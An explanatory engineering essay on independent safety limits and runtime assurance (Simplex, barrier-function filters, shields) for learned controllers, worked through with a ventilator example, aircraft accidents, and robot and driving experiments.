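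A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, with very little documentation, so the accidents are weak evidence about how often well-made software fails, but better evidence about what happens when it does. Three decades later, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that where machines still had hardware backups, software often controlled those backups.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX crashed two airliners because it acted on a false reading. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down in certain conditions so that the aircraft would feel to pilots like the previous 737. Fortune (2020) reports that in both crashes a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation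 and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS acted on only one. The crashes show that a limit can be as dangerous as a controller if it can move the controls based on one sensor's reading. They do not show a danger peculiar to learned software, because MCAS followed rules that people had written.

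Boeing relied on the pilots as the second layer. But the Safety-Critical Systems Club recounts that in a simulator test in early 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. AirInsight quotes the House report as saying that pilots were largely unaware of the system. It adds that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that an international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification.

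In its review of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), named three safety issues with MCAS itself: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, MCAS now switches off if the two sensors disagree, and Boeing has limited how much MCAS can do in total. The software compares the two sensor values after the flight computers have processed them, so it can also catch a processing error.

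MCAS can safely switch off because pilots can fly without it, but a ventilator that stopped would suffocate a paralysed patient. If a ventilator's two pressure sensors disagree, it has to keep running without knowing which reading is wrong. Designers could have the limit act on the higher reading, which guards against overpressure but causes needless trips whenever a sensor drifts upward.

### What standards and laws ask for

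Under IEC 62304, the medical software standard, a manufacturer assigning a safety class must assume that the software fails and then consider how much harm could follow, so it doesn't have to estimate how often the software will fail. Protection outside the software can lower the class, because it reduces the harm. The Milano team relied on this rule when it put everything except the supervisor in the most lenient class.

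This gives the manufacturer of a learned controller a practical reason to add a separate limit, since a lower class means less demanding development work. But each protection counts only against the harm it prevents. A relief valve does not help a patient whose controller has stopped delivering breaths, so the valve alone would not justify a lower class.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, also treats software differently from parts that wear out. According to Ladkin, it classifies software failures as systematic, meaning that they come from the design, and sets its numerical targets for complete safety functions, not for software alone. Bansal and colleagues report that ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft prohibit a safety layer from using machine-learning output that nobody can verify. Grosvenor and colleagues find that guidance for nuclear power, aviation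 and space is converging on independent checks while the system runs. They acknowledge that their sources include proposed rules, concept papers and research as well as official policy, so these checks are not yet a common legal requirement.

The European Union's AI Act is less specific. It allows high-risk systems to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It therefore permits a separate limit but does not require one or specify how independent a backup must be. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

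### What the controller and the limit must not share

The accidents and recalls suggest seven things to keep separate. The table applies them to a ventilator with a learned controller and an electronic pressure limit.

| Keep separate | What can go wrong if they share it | A way to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One fluctuation stops both, as in the Philips V60, where it could stop the ventilator and its alarm | A separate supply line and battery for the limit |
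| Clock | A frozen clock stops the controller, and the limit's delay never runs out | A separate timer that trips the limit if it stops |
| Sensor | A reading that is too low makes the controller raise the pressure and keeps the limit from acting | A second sensor on its own tube, so that one blockage cannot affect both |
| Actuator path | The limit orders a jammed valve to close, and nothing happens | A different valve that lets the gas out |
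| Code | The same bug causes the failure and hides it | A different program on another processor, or a spring with no program at all |
| Training data | Both misjudge a kind of lung that was rare in the records | A fixed threshold that does not come from training |
| Right to change settings | A faulty update or command raises the limit | A threshold that only a person can change, by hand |

The Therac-25 broke the last rule as well, because the software that ran its treatments also let operators change the interlock limits.

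A spring-loaded relief valve satisfies nearly the whole list because it has no power supply, clock, sensor, code or training data. But it shares the patient's tubing with the controller, so a blockage between the patient and the valve could keep it from protecting the patient. An electronic limit is still useful at pressures below the valve's high setting, but its designers have to check it against every row.

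A diagram alone can't establish that the limit is independent of the controller. Ladkin describes developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Ventilator engineers can test for hidden connections in the same way. They can cut the controller's power, freeze its clock and block its sensor tube in turn, checking after each fault that the limit still acts at the right pressure.

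### Does strict separation waste information?

A limit that ignores everything the controller knows will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. Bansal and colleagues make this objection about self-driving cars. They start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a simple safety layer uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, to look for obstacles that the learned system has missed. Its designers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height is at least:

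k × distance + b

The numbers k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. A distant obstacle must be taller to guarantee detection, so the rule also determines how fast the car can safely drive. The safety layer has no information about where the lanes are and can only brake to a stop, so it may stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

Their new design, Synergistic Simplex, lets information pass in both directions. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limit that the action would break. The learned system can then propose another action, and the safety layer imposes its own action if the second proposal also fails the check. This doesn't reduce safety as long as the check is sound and the reply arrives in time. In the first section's example, where a cap of 40 cmH2O cut an 800 mL breath short, a limit that worked this way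 could send the cap to the controller before the breath and accept a revised breath of 600 mL.

Passing information from the learned system to the safety layer is riskier. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses the learned system's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those in lanes farther away. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is independent of the learned obstacle detection that the safety layer guards. They prohibit the safety layer from using an earlier processing step that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both.

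The guarantee covers cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. The formulas also show the consequences when both fail. Suppose a lane error causes a dangerous driving decision 10% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 50% of the time.

| Design | Danger if only obstacle detection fails | Danger if lane detection fails too |
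|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 50% | 55% |
| Strictly separate safety layer | 0% | 10% |
| Safety layer that uses lane detection | 0% | 32.5% |

Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if double failures are rare, and the proof's definition of independence does not ensure that. It requires that neither function feed into the other but allows both to use the same source. Bansal and colleagues themselves give an example in which lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor inputs, so one bad input might make both fail. They assume that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct, which excludes this kind of common-cause failure.

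A ventilator's designers could face a similar choice over coughs, which can briefly push the pressure above a limit. A learned cough detector could delay the electronic limit's response. But if it misclassified a jammed inlet valve as a cough, a half-second delay would add about 42 cmH2O in the reference lung at the 100 litres a minute used earlier. The designers could cap the delay at a tenth of a second, which would add about 8 cmH2O, and keep a spring valve that no software can adjust as a backup.

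## How can a simple mechanism overrule a learned controller in time?

A limit with its own sensor and power supply still has to act before the patient comes to harm. With a stuck inlet valve, the reference lung reaches 80 cmH2O in 0.8 seconds, so the limit has only a fraction of a second to act. It can cut off extreme values, hand control to a simpler controller, or adjust each command just enough to keep it safe.

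These are all forms of runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a controller while it runs and overrides it before the system leaves its safety envelope. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the proof of safety covers only the mechanism, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain a learned controller. They add that the mechanism should increase confidence in a controller that already works fairly well, not replace that confidence.

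### Clamps

A clamp replaces any value above a fixed maximum with the maximum itself. For example, a ventilator could clamp the flow of gas at 60 L/min:

actual flow = the smaller of the commanded flow and 60 L/min

A hard clamp passes a command of 24 L/min, the flow of the ordinary breath, unchanged and reduces a command of 100 L/min to the maximum of 60. A smooth clamp approaches the maximum gradually, which avoids a sudden corner in the flow but also alters commands that were already safe. With one of the formulas that Hobbs and colleagues list, 60 × tanh(command / 60), a command of 24 L/min becomes 22.8, and the reference lung receives 380 mL instead of 400.

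A clamp on flow does not limit the pressure, because the pressure also depends on how long the gas flows. At the permitted 60 L/min, the pressure inside the reference lung reaches 35 cmH2O after 0.6 seconds and keeps rising. The ventilator therefore needs a clamp on the pressure itself, such as a relief valve.

A clamp does not predict, so it acts only once the value has reached the limit, which for some systems is too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2ad). At 8 metres per second squared, that maximum is about 100 km/h at 50 metres from the wall and 50 km/h at 12.5 metres, so a useful limit for the car has to depend on both speed and distance.

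Lungs are easier to protect, because gas has little momentum and the flow stops almost as soon as the inlet valve closes. Most of the delay comes from the sensor, the processor and the valve. During that delay, the pressure rises by:

extra pressure = flow × delay / compliance

At a flow of 100 L/min (1,667 mL/s), a 50-millisecond delay lets another 83 mL into the reference lung and raises its pressure by about 4 cmH2O. A clamp meant to hold the lung to 35 cmH2O or less must therefore trip at about 31. If the compliance is 10 mL/cmH2O, the same delay adds about 8 cmH2O, and the clamp must trip at about 27.

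### Handing control to a fallback

The Simplex architecture has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which of them operates the valves. If the complex controller fails to deliver a breath, the fallback can deliver it, which a clamp cannot do.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but cannot prove the same of the fast one. They run the fast program in an environment where it can rearrange items but not change them, then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so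 the output is always correctly sorted, whatever the fast program does.

A ventilator's monitor cannot check a command in this way, because there is no single correct flow to compare it with. Sha's solution is to check whether the fallback could still cope after the command. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command, and otherwise it lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight control software and a second controller based on the older 747's. The main software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second controller can handle.

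That range is the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. This is hard for a computer to check, so *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition with a finite horizon. From a recoverable state, the fallback must keep the system within its limits for a set time and, by the end of that time, bring it into a smaller set of states where the fallback can hold it indefinitely. For a ventilator, the smaller set could be the ordinary cycle of timed breaths.

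In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues set out what the monitor does at each check:

1. It reads the state of the system and the complex controller's command.
2. It calculates every state the system could reach before the next check.
3. It verifies that none of those states breaks a limit.
4. It verifies that every state the system could be in at the next check is recoverable.
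5. If both tests succeed, it lets the command through. Otherwise it switches to the fallback.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, the fourth step guarantees that it will be in one at the next check, and therefore at every later check. The third step covers the time between checks. This proof does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so it applies equally to a neural network.

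Suppose a ventilator's monitor checks every 50 milliseconds, the fallback needs another 50 to close the inlet valve, and the pressure in the lung must not exceed 35 cmH2O. If the monitor assumes the worst flow, 100 L/min, the pressure could rise by 4.2 cmH2O in each 50-millisecond period. The monitor must then switch whenever it finds the pressure above 26.7, which is uncomfortably close to the 25 that an ordinary breath reaches. If it uses the actual command of 24 L/min, the pressure can rise by only 1 cmH2O per period, and the monitor can wait until 33. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a similar rule based on time, in which the monitor switches when the system could leave the safe region in less than two checking periods.

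The same method can protect a patient from too little air. A pressure limit forbids something from ever happening, whereas a rule against missed breaths requires something to happen within a set time. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) enforce both kinds of rule in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, and knew of no earlier Simplex work that enforced more than the first kind. A ventilator's rule might require a breath of at least 300 mL to start within six seconds of the previous one. If the learned controller stopped, the monitor would start the fallback shortly before the six seconds ran out.

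The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio three times. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

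The system also needs a rule for when the fallback returns control to the learned controller. Once the fallback opens the outlet, the pressure in the reference lung falls below the switching level within a fraction of a second. If the learned controller took over again at once, it could make the same mistake in the next breath. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time. Hobbs and colleagues call a design latched if the fallback stays in control until a release condition is met. On a ventilator, that condition could be a nurse or doctor reviewing why the switch happened.

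### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching to a fallback can be a drastic response to a breath that is only slightly too large. A safety filter keeps the learned controller in use and replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain in detail. The function, h, measures the margin left before the limit. It is positive while the system is within the limit and zero at the limit. In its simplest form, the filter allows only commands that satisfy:

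dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a constant the engineer chooses. The margin can shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. After a time t, at least e^(−γt) of the original margin is left, so in theory the system can approach the limit but never cross it.

For the reference lung, ignoring any effort by the patient, let the limit be 35 cmH2O in the lung itself. The margin is then h = 35 − lung pressure. Gas flowing in raises the lung pressure at a rate of flow / compliance, and the margin shrinks at the same rate. The condition becomes:

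−flow / compliance ≥ −γ × h

flow ≤ γ × compliance × h

With γ = 5 per second and a compliance of 20, the filter allows 100 mL/s, or 6 L/min, for every cmH2O of margin.

| Lung pressure (cmH2O) | Margin h (cmH2O) | Highest flow allowed (L/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 180 |
| 25 | 10 | 60 |
| 31 | 4 | 24 |
| 33 | 2 | 12 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary breath has a flow of 24 L/min and ends at a lung pressure of 25, so the filter never changes it. If the controller commands 800 mL at the same flow, the filter lets the first 520 mL through unchanged, then slows the gas progressively so the total approaches 600 mL.

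The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. The table below compares three values of γ against a clamp on lung pressure. In the last column, the controller commands 100 L/min and the pressure reading is 50 milliseconds old.

| Design | Lung pressure at which it starts to slow a flow of 24 L/min | Highest lung pressure with the late reading |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, γ = 1 | 15 | Below 35 |
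| Filter, γ = 5 | 31 | Below 35 |
| Filter, γ = 20 | 34 | About 37 |
| Clamp at 35 | 35 | About 39 |

With γ = 1, the filter slows an ordinary breath from its midpoint, which would leave the patient short of air or make the breath longer. With γ = 20, it hardly interferes, but it doesn't start to slow the fast flow until the true pressure is already 35. A clamp behaves like a filter with an extremely large γ.

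If an error pushes the pressure past the limit, the formula gives a negative flow, which means gas must leave the lung. At 37 cmH2O, the flow is −12 L/min. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because the filter drives the system back to safety. But an inlet valve can't draw gas out, so a ventilator's filter would also have to control the outlet valve.

A lung is an easy case because only one quantity changes, and closing the inlet always stops the pressure from rising. For a robot with many joints, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command nearest to the controller's. Kim and colleagues warn that a safe command may not exist. If the margin h measured only a car's distance from a wall, the car could be two feet away with brakes too weak to stop it in time. The margin should therefore measure the distance to the edge of the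 recoverable region, the set of states from which the system can still be kept safe, which is much harder to calculate than the distance to a wall.

### Shields for discrete choices

A program that chooses ventilator settings often picks from a list, so it may not be possible to reduce its choice slightly. A shield can instead rule out unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that can either give the learned program a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the program chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe.

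IntelliLung's list of 1,870 permitted combinations resembles the first arrangement, but it is the same for every patient, whereas a shield's list depends on the current state. With PEEP at 5 and a plateau limit of 30 cmH2O, a shield would allow breaths of up to 500 mL for the reference lung, but only 250 mL if compliance fell to 10 mL/cmH2O.

A shield also has to account for what could happen later. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating control as a game in which the environment and the system take turns. A state counts as safe only if the system has a safe reply to everything the environment might do from then on. Suppose a program could also order a muscle relaxant. The drug does not raise the airway pressure, so a check on its immediate effect would allow it. But if the ventilator then failed, the patient could no longer breathe through the anti-asphyxia valve. A shield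 would therefore forbid the drug until a second source of breaths was ready.

Alshiekh and colleagues' method works only if its model of the environment includes ventilator failures. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real patient and machine might do. The method therefore moves the work of foreseeing dangers from the learned program to the people who write the model.

### When the model of the lung is wrong

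The filter's formula contains the lung's compliance, which can change within minutes. Suppose the filter estimates lung pressure from the volume of gas delivered and a stored compliance of 20, but the true compliance has fallen to 10. After 400 mL above the resting volume, the two pressures are:

estimated: 5 + 400 / 20 = 25 cmH2O

true: 5 + 400 / 10 = 45 cmH2O

The filter calculates a margin of 10 cmH2O and allows a flow of 60 L/min, although the lung is already 10 cmH2O above the limit. The proof still holds for the modelled lung. Hobbs and colleagues state more generally that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

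Designers can allow for a range of compliances by having the filter assume the lowest. A filter that assumed a compliance of 10 would keep every breath below 300 mL. In the reference lung, with its true compliance of 20, 300 mL produces only 20 cmH2O, so the filter would withhold a quarter of the ordinary breath to guard against a drop in compliance that might never happen.

A spring-loaded valve needs no such estimate, because the pressure itself pushes it open. A filter can get much of this advantage by measuring airway pressure and subtracting the part due to resistance. An error in the compliance estimate then affects only how fast the pressure may approach the limit. If the true compliance is 10 and the filter assumes 20, it allows twice the intended flow, as if γ were 10, but it still brings the flow to zero at 35 cmH2O. A sound design therefore measures the quantity it has to limit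 and uses the model only to set how early the flow starts to slow.

Even direct measurement misses part of the strain if the patient is trying to breathe, because the breathing muscles stretch the lung without raising the airway pressure. In the reference lung, a sustained effort of 10 cmH2O can draw in an extra 200 mL at the same airway pressure, and neither a pressure filter nor a spring would respond.

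### Where to set the threshold

If a limit trips falsely once in every 100,000 breaths, it will act needlessly about twice a week on a patient who receives 20 breaths a minute, or about 200,000 a week. A unit with 20 ventilators would have about 40 false trips a week.

Raising the threshold reduces false trips but lets larger errors through. Suppose the measured peak pressure of the ordinary breath follows a bell curve with a mean of 27 cmH2O and a standard deviation of 2 cmH2O. The last column shows the largest breath a faulty controller could deliver at the usual flow without reaching the threshold, assuming an exact reading.

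| Threshold for airway pressure (cmH2O) | False trips per patient | Largest breath that passes (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 39 a day | 520 |
| 35 | 6 a week | 560 |
| 37 | 1 every four months | 600 |

Raising the threshold by 4 cmH2O makes false trips rare instead of constant, but it lets an undetected bad breath deliver 80 mL more. Real pressures would probably cause more false trips than a bell curve predicts, because coughs produce occasional high peaks, which is a reason to set thresholds from recordings of patients. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose calibrating the thresholds of runtime monitors through testing.

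Designers can also make the limit wait out brief spikes such as coughs, but the wait adds to the delay.

False trips may greatly outnumber real ones. A controller that causes dangerous overpressure once in 1,000 hours, the rate used in the earlier test calculation, delivers 1.2 million breaths in that time. One false trip per 100,000 breaths would then mean 12 false trips for each real one. Staff who have seen a dozen needless trips may be slow to take the next one seriously.

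The harm from a false trip depends on what happens next. If the trip only cuts one breath short, two a week are harmless. If it starts a fallback that ventilates adequately, the patient loses little more than the benefit of the learned controller. If it stops the ventilator, as in the ResMed recall, even one a year may be too many. A good fallback therefore allows a stricter threshold.

### Chattering

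Near a limit, the mechanism may take control and release it many times a second, which engineers call chattering. This wears out moving parts, and in a ventilator it would make the gas flow in jerks.

Recent papers disagree about which designs cause chattering. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to designs that switch between controllers, and describes the corrections of barrier filters as smooth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) counts chattering as a drawback of barrier filters and prefers Simplex. Sensor noise may explain the disagreement. With a perfect pressure reading, the lung filter reduces the flow smoothly. But an error of 1 cmH2O changes the allowed flow by 6 L/min, half of what the filter allows at 33 cmH2O,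 so a noisy sensor makes the flow jump. A switch can cause even larger jumps, because it alternates between full flow and none.

Averaging out the noise to stop chattering can be dangerous. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) tested a filter that received readings already smoothed outside it. The chattering disappeared, but the filter no longer influenced the system, and every run broke the safety limit. The paper's own design builds a memory of past states into the filter. This design cut chattering by over 99% compared with an equally safe filter and broke no limits. With less suitable settings, the memory made the filter respond late, and 8% of runs broke the limit.

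Another remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching to the fallback and back again. A ventilator might switch to the fallback at 33 cmH2O and return only below 20. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) used a smoothed form of hysteresis in one of its two designs, but that design needed tuning by hand and some chattering remained. The other design avoided chattering without such tuning but works for fewer kinds of problem.

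*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) blends the normal and safe modes gradually instead of switching between them. Jäger and colleagues object that two blended controllers can work against each other or settle in a state that neither would reach on its own, which makes it hard to prove such a design safe.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that ordinary safety filters can also create unintended resting states. Suppose a learned controller ends each inhalation when the lung pressure reaches 40 cmH2O, and a filter keeps the pressure below 35. The pressure never reaches 40, so the inhalation never ends. The lung stays inflated just below the limit, and the patient cannot breathe out even though the filter is working as designed. A pressure filter therefore also needs a time limit on inhalation.

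### Over-caution

A mechanism that intervenes too often wastes the learned controller's abilities. Kim and colleagues say much of this over-caution arises because many designs check whether the fallback could take over safely, even when the learned controller could have continued without danger.

Suppose a car with a learned controller is approaching a level crossing, and its fallback is to brake to a stop. Model predictive shielding checks whether the car would be safe if the learned controller drove for one more short step and the fallback then took over. Near the crossing, this check fails because the car would stop on the rails. The method therefore brakes before the crossing and never lets the car cross, even when no train is coming. A newer method, gatekeeper, tries many possible handover times and picks the latest safe one, so it can let the car drive across and brake on the far side.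 However, it has to predict the learned controller's behaviour over a longer period.

Limits can also be over-cautious because the exact recoverable region is usually too hard to compute, so engineers use a smaller region that they can prove safe. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge this region while the system runs. When the learned controller's next action would leave the known region, the fallback takes over, and the software tries to prove that the fallback could have recovered from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the region and does not intervene there next time. On a ventilator, this would let the software widen its own limits based on a lung model, so there should also be a fixed pressure limit that it cannot change.

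Jäger and colleagues instead prepare several fallbacks in advance and work out at each moment which could recover the system. In their robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The worst case matters for safety, and a delay that long would add only about 0.3 cmH2O in the reference lung at 100 L/min.

### What a guarantee assumes

Papers on these designs often state that the system will stay safe whatever the learned controller does. That guarantee rests on several assumptions, and a ventilator could violate any of them:

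- **The system starts in a recoverable state.** Wang and colleagues make this an explicit condition. A patient whose lungs are already overfilled when the filter starts does not meet it.
- **The model covers the real patient.** A sudden drop in compliance or a leak in the tubing can take the lung outside it.
- **The readings are correct and recent.** If a sensor reads 10 cmH2O too low, the filter holds the lung at 45 instead of 35.
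- **The hardware works.** Yang and colleagues note that Simplex is not intended to tolerate hardware failures, such as a jammed inlet valve.
- **The monitor and fallback run on time.** According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), they must run correctly in every control cycle. Sha adds that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt them.
- **Somebody has verified the fallback.** Maderbacher and colleagues find that many papers simply assume this.
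- **The limits describe the harm.** A pressure limit does not cover the slow injury from slightly oversized breaths.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the neural network under Linux, and the monitor and fallback under a separate operating system with predictable timing. If the network misses a deadline, the fallback takes over. But both operating systems run on one chip, so a power fault could stop them together.

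For complicated systems, the limit itself may be learned. Wang and colleagues find that exact methods suit systems with few variables and a known model, and they recommend learning-based methods when there are many variables. A neural network then supplies the function h, which brings back the difficulty that a simple limit was meant to avoid. To address this, a complicated program can search for h while a separate program checks the answer. Yang and colleagues use a numerical solver for the search and an independent logic checker for the check, so an error in the solver cannot make an unsafe region pass as safe. The reference lung needs none of these methods, because one pressure reading shows how close it is to the limit.

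## What happened when learned controllers were run inside such limits?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, simple limits kept a pendulum upright and stopped a rover from hitting a wall and a simulated car from hitting an obstacle. But a delivery robot strayed more than 11 metres from its path under a limit that had never failed in an idealised simulation without wheel slip. In most of these tests, the researchers caused the fault on purpose, so the results show how well a limit handles a fault but give little evidence of how often a learned controller would cause one.

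### Two machines that had to react quickly

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for two machines, each controlled by a neural network. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a free-swinging pole on its end. A small network, trained in simulation, set the motor's voltage every 4 milliseconds. A monitor calculated an instability index from the angles of the arm and pole and their rates of change. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback controller can recover. The fallback took over when the index reached 1, and the network resumed control when it fell below 0.1.

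When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards falling. The fallback took over and kept it from falling, and the network then resumed control. Nesti and colleagues do not count the takeovers or measure any loss of performance. They acknowledge that an ordinary controller can balance this pendulum, so the network wasn't really needed.

In 10,000 measurements, the network's slowest reply took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. A slightly slower reply would have triggered the fallback, even if its content was fine.

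A strict guarantee requires the monitor to predict the pole's next state, because one bad command could push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues skipped this prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never saw the omission cause a failure on the pendulum, but looking too short a distance ahead caused the problem with the delivery robot.

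Their second machine, a rover, drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its network received three distances from a lidar, a laser sensor, and set the speed and steering. The limit used the same distances to cap the speed at 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and at 1 metre per second closer in. If the rover got closer still, the limit stopped it until a person allowed the network to continue.

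The network and the limit had separate processor cores and memory, but they shared a circuit board and the lidar. Neither would have detected an obstacle that the lidar missed.

The rover passed three tests:

- Nesti and colleagues commanded it to drive at a wall at nearly 3 metres per second, and it stopped without a collision.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the limit ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. At the network's top speed of 1 metre per second, the rover travels 10 centimetres in that time.
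- They doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The limit slowed the rover in the turns, and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

In ordinary driving the speed caps never took effect, because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and generous side margins would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues chose smaller margins, partly because the network was slow enough for these to suffice. The limit's protection at the sides therefore depended on the network's low top speed, which the simulated attack then removed.

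The rover survived the attack, but it weaved more at the higher speed, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. A ventilator's pressure limit could have the same weakness if engineers set it for the flows the learned controller normally commands. They should test it with the highest flow the valve can deliver.

### A robot that needed more warning than its simulation suggested

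The delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path, as it might on a pavement. Jäger and colleagues gave it two fallback controllers, a slower and a faster version of the same path-following rules. The monitor and all the controllers relied on the same estimate of the robot's position and heading. The researchers created faults by reversing the main controller's steering commands. The main controller also followed written rules in these runs, so they tested the limit and not a learned controller.

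In theory, the monitor needs to look only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead when it checks whether a fallback could still recover. That worked in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. Jäger and colleagues then added wheel slip and sensor noise to the simulation, and later repeated the test on the real robot.

| Look-ahead (s) | Largest deviation in simulation with slip (m) | Largest deviation of the real robot (m) | Takeovers on the real robot | Times the real robot broke the limit |
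|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 70 | 0 |

The two columns of deviations can be compared directly because both are for a gentle circle with one fallback available. The last two columns total all the real runs, including those on tighter circles and those with both fallbacks. On the tightest circle, with the shortest look-ahead, the real robot ended up 11.44 metres off its path.

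The simulation with slip matched the real robot fairly well at the longer settings but poorly at the shortest, where the real robot strayed almost twice as far. Even at half a second, the real robot broke the limit three times, always when the monitor could switch between the two fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues had added that option so that the monitor would interfere less.

A longer look-ahead makes the monitor act earlier, which compensates for wheel slip and delays that the model omits. But Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial, so their proof does not cover it. They suggest adding slip and delays to the model. The same kind of error could affect a ventilator. If the model assumes that the inlet valve closes in 50 milliseconds but it takes 200, a flow of 100 L/min raises the pressure in the reference lung 12.5 cmH2O above the prediction.

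A fallback that acts earlier may also act more often. On the gentle circle with a half-second look-ahead, the fallbacks took control 80 times, although Jäger and colleagues had injected at most 30 faults. A long fault can cause several takeovers, so it is hard to tell how many were unnecessary. The researchers traced at least one false alarm, on another circle, to the robot recalculating its path.

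Sensor noise also forced a compromise in how many points along the path the monitor uses to estimate how sharply it bends. With few points, noise causes false alarms, but with many, the monitor can underestimate a sudden bend. Jäger and colleagues used many points on the real robot, accepting some risk of a missed danger to avoid false alarms.

One test used a learned controller, a network trained to copy a human driver. It drove an urban test track three times with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Excluding the start and finish of each run, the fallbacks took over three times in total, for about a second each, at one sharp bend. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path. This is encouraging, and the limit took up very little driving time. But there was no run with the limit off, so the network might have stayed within a metre of the path without help.

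### What caution cost the simulated cars

A limit that stops every accident can still have drawbacks that make it impractical. Bansal and colleagues measured these drawbacks in a driving simulator. They tested the strictly separate safety layer described earlier and the Synergistic Simplex layer, which also uses lane detection. Both layers depend on the same lidar as the learned system.

Bansal and colleagues imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned system's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in place. They ran each combination ten times.

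| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane | Average time of finished routes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 |
| Strictly separate layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Layer that uses lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 |

With the obstacle in the car's lane, both layers prevented every collision. With the obstacle in the next lane, even the unprotected car drove past safely, but the strict layer still stopped nine cars out of ten. Lane detection reduced the needless stops to three, but the cars that finished took about 44% longer than the unprotected ones. Some of that slowdown was necessary, because the unprotected car drove too fast for the safety layer to guarantee that it could stop in time.

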